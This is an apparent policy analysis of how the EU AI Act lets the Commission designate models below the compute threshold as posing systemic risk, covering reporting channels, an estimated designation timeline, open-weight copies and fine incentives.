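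These powers are harder to use on a model that has not been classified as posing systemic risk. Article 92 of the AI Act allows evaluations to check a provider's compliance when the information it supplied is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of models that already have that status. Testing whether a model should have the status fits neither purpose well. A qualified alert from the scientific panel would give the Commission a clearer legal basis, because Article 90 lets it use its investigative powers to assess the matter raised.

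In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A developer whose model is below the compute threshold does not break the systemic-risk duties by ignoring them before designation, unless the Commission can show that the model already had high-impact capabilities. Interim measures are therefore least useful when a dangerous model's legal status is still in doubt.

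### How the AI Office would find an unflagged model

The Act gives the AI Office much more information about models above the compute threshold. The table compares two developers based outside the EU.

| | Closed model above 10^25 FLOP | Open-weight model below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of knowing that the model will meet it | None |
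| Technical documentation | Required | Not required before designation |
| Representative in the EU | Required | Not required before designation |
| Report of a serious incident | Required | Not required before designation |
| Who has to act first | The provider | The Commission or the scientific panel |

Even the first column relies on providers' honesty. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises in the November newsletter, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute figures. Outside estimates could expose a large understatement but not a small one. If a developer used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24, the difference would be within the factor of two by which the usual estimation methods can disagree.

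*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened for reports from outside. Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach of rules that only the AI Office enforces. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report that its provider's documentation, copyright policy or security falls short. People who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

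All three tools are meant for breaches of the rules, and a capable model with modest training compute may not breach any. Someone could still use the complaint tool to draw attention to such a model, but it isn't designed to encourage that. The whistleblower tool is more promising for exposing a false compute figure, because an employee may know the real one.

The AI Office can easily learn that a well-known open-weight model exists, because developers announce new models and publish their benchmark results to attract users, as DeepSeek did with V3. The Office follows such developments, and in November it presented a review of AI capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum. But it doesn't have comparable results for every promising model, so it has to use the developers' own figures to decide which ones to test.

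Other models are easier to miss. A company may make an ordinary model exceptional with a little extra training, as Weibo did with VibeThinker, and release it among thousands of other modified models. A little-known developer may sell access to a closed model to a few business customers without publishing any results. A model may also reach millions of people through small apps whose users don't know which model they are using.

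The Commission could reduce the last problem by sharing information between its departments. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends connecting the AI Office's risk assessments with those of the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, according to Uuk's October newsletter. That team already collects user figures for large services such as ChatGPT, but not for small apps.

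After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. These accounts can both be true if the blog post came before the notification. OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents, whereas a developer below the threshold could stay silent, and the AI Office would have to rely on voluntary disclosure such as a blog post.

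Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the AI Office still depends on providers' own definitions of "frontier" and "safe", even when it has access to their documents. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind providers' safety claims. This would help outsiders compare the large companies, but providers of models below the compute threshold may not have made any safety claims to compare.

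### From release to designation

Suppose a company outside the EU releases an open-weight model on 4 January 2027. Training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and the model is about as capable as the best public ones. The table estimates how long designation would take. All the durations are assumptions, and only the second column is based on the law.

| Step | Time limit in the AI Act | Fast case | Slow case |
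|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office notices the model and decides to investigate | None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| The scientific panel prepares and adopts an alert | None | Skipped | 6 weeks |
| The AI Office tests the model | None | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| The provider answers a request for information | Set in each request | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| The provider comments on the planned decision | None | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
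| The Commission adopts its decision | None | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| **Total until designation** | None | **15 weeks (19 April 2027)** | **48 weeks (6 December 2027)** |
| The provider puts the required measures in place | Duties apply from designation | 4 more weeks | 12 more weeks |

The fast case assumes that the Commission acts on its own initiative and that nothing goes wrong. METR's tests take at least about two weeks. The three weeks for comments are based on the rules on fines, which give a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. Those rules do not apply to designation, but a much shorter period would make a legal challenge more likely. In the slow case, the four steps from testing to the decision take 34 weeks, as long as the iPadOS investigation.

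The request for information is the step most likely to take longer. The developer of an open-weight model need not have a representative in the EU before designation, so the AI Office might have nobody there to write to. According to Euractiv, the Commission has to send another request before it can fine a company that does not answer. It could designate the model without the company's answers, using its own tests and public information. These would be reasonable evidence of the model's capability but weak evidence of how the company trained it or how many people use it.

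By comparison, a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold on 4 January would have to notify the Commission by 18 January, and the model would already be in the systemic-risk category.

### Newer models and copies

If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model that matched the leading model on its release would have about half the leading model's horizon by the end of the fast procedure and an eighth by the end of the slow one. If the cut-off were a quarter of the leading model's horizon, the model would leave the category after about 31 weeks. The fast procedure would finish before then, but the slow one would finish four months too late.

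The Commission could perhaps judge the model as it stood when the investigation began, since Article 3(64) does not specify a date for the comparison. But if the model had fallen far behind by the time of the decision, the provider would have a good argument that the extra duties were no longer proportionate, and could ask for a reassessment six months after the decision.

People can copy an open-weight model much sooner than that. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later, before the AI Office would have finished testing V3 even in the fast case. On the same day as R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, built on models from Alibaba and Meta and trained on R1's output. A later designation of V3 would probably not have covered them.

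Designation could not have recalled copies of the original model, which was already widely distributed, but it would still have had some value because DeepSeek would have had to assess the risks of later versions and report serious incidents.

### Whether the threat of designation is enough

The power might influence providers even if the Commission rarely uses it. A developer that expects designation may start testing for dangerous capabilities early, and may answer questions after only a letter from the AI Office. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and one of the grounds is failing to supply requested information. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €50 million it amounts to 30% of turnover. That is a serious threat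 if the Commission can collect the fine, which would be difficult if the company has no assets in the EU.

There is some evidence that providers cooperate without a formal order. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the August requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, although not enough of them. But most of this evidence seems to come from companies that already had duties under the Act. It shows that they prefer to deal with the AI Office informally, but it doesn't show that a company with no extra duties would take them on early.

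The copyright requests suggest that a rule alone doesn't ensure compliance. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data. Many published little or nothing, according to Euractiv, and the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. That duty was clear and already in force, whereas designation is only a possibility for any given developer.

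Developers also have little incentive to prepare because they cannot be fined for failing to meet the extra duties before designation. Preparing early only saves the added cost of rushing to comply afterwards. If a developer puts the chance of designation at 5% and that added cost at €2 million, preparing early is worth about €100,000, far less than a serious safety testing programme would cost. There appears to be no public example of a developer below the threshold adopting the Article 55 duties to avoid designation. A first designation would probably make other developers think their own designation more likely.
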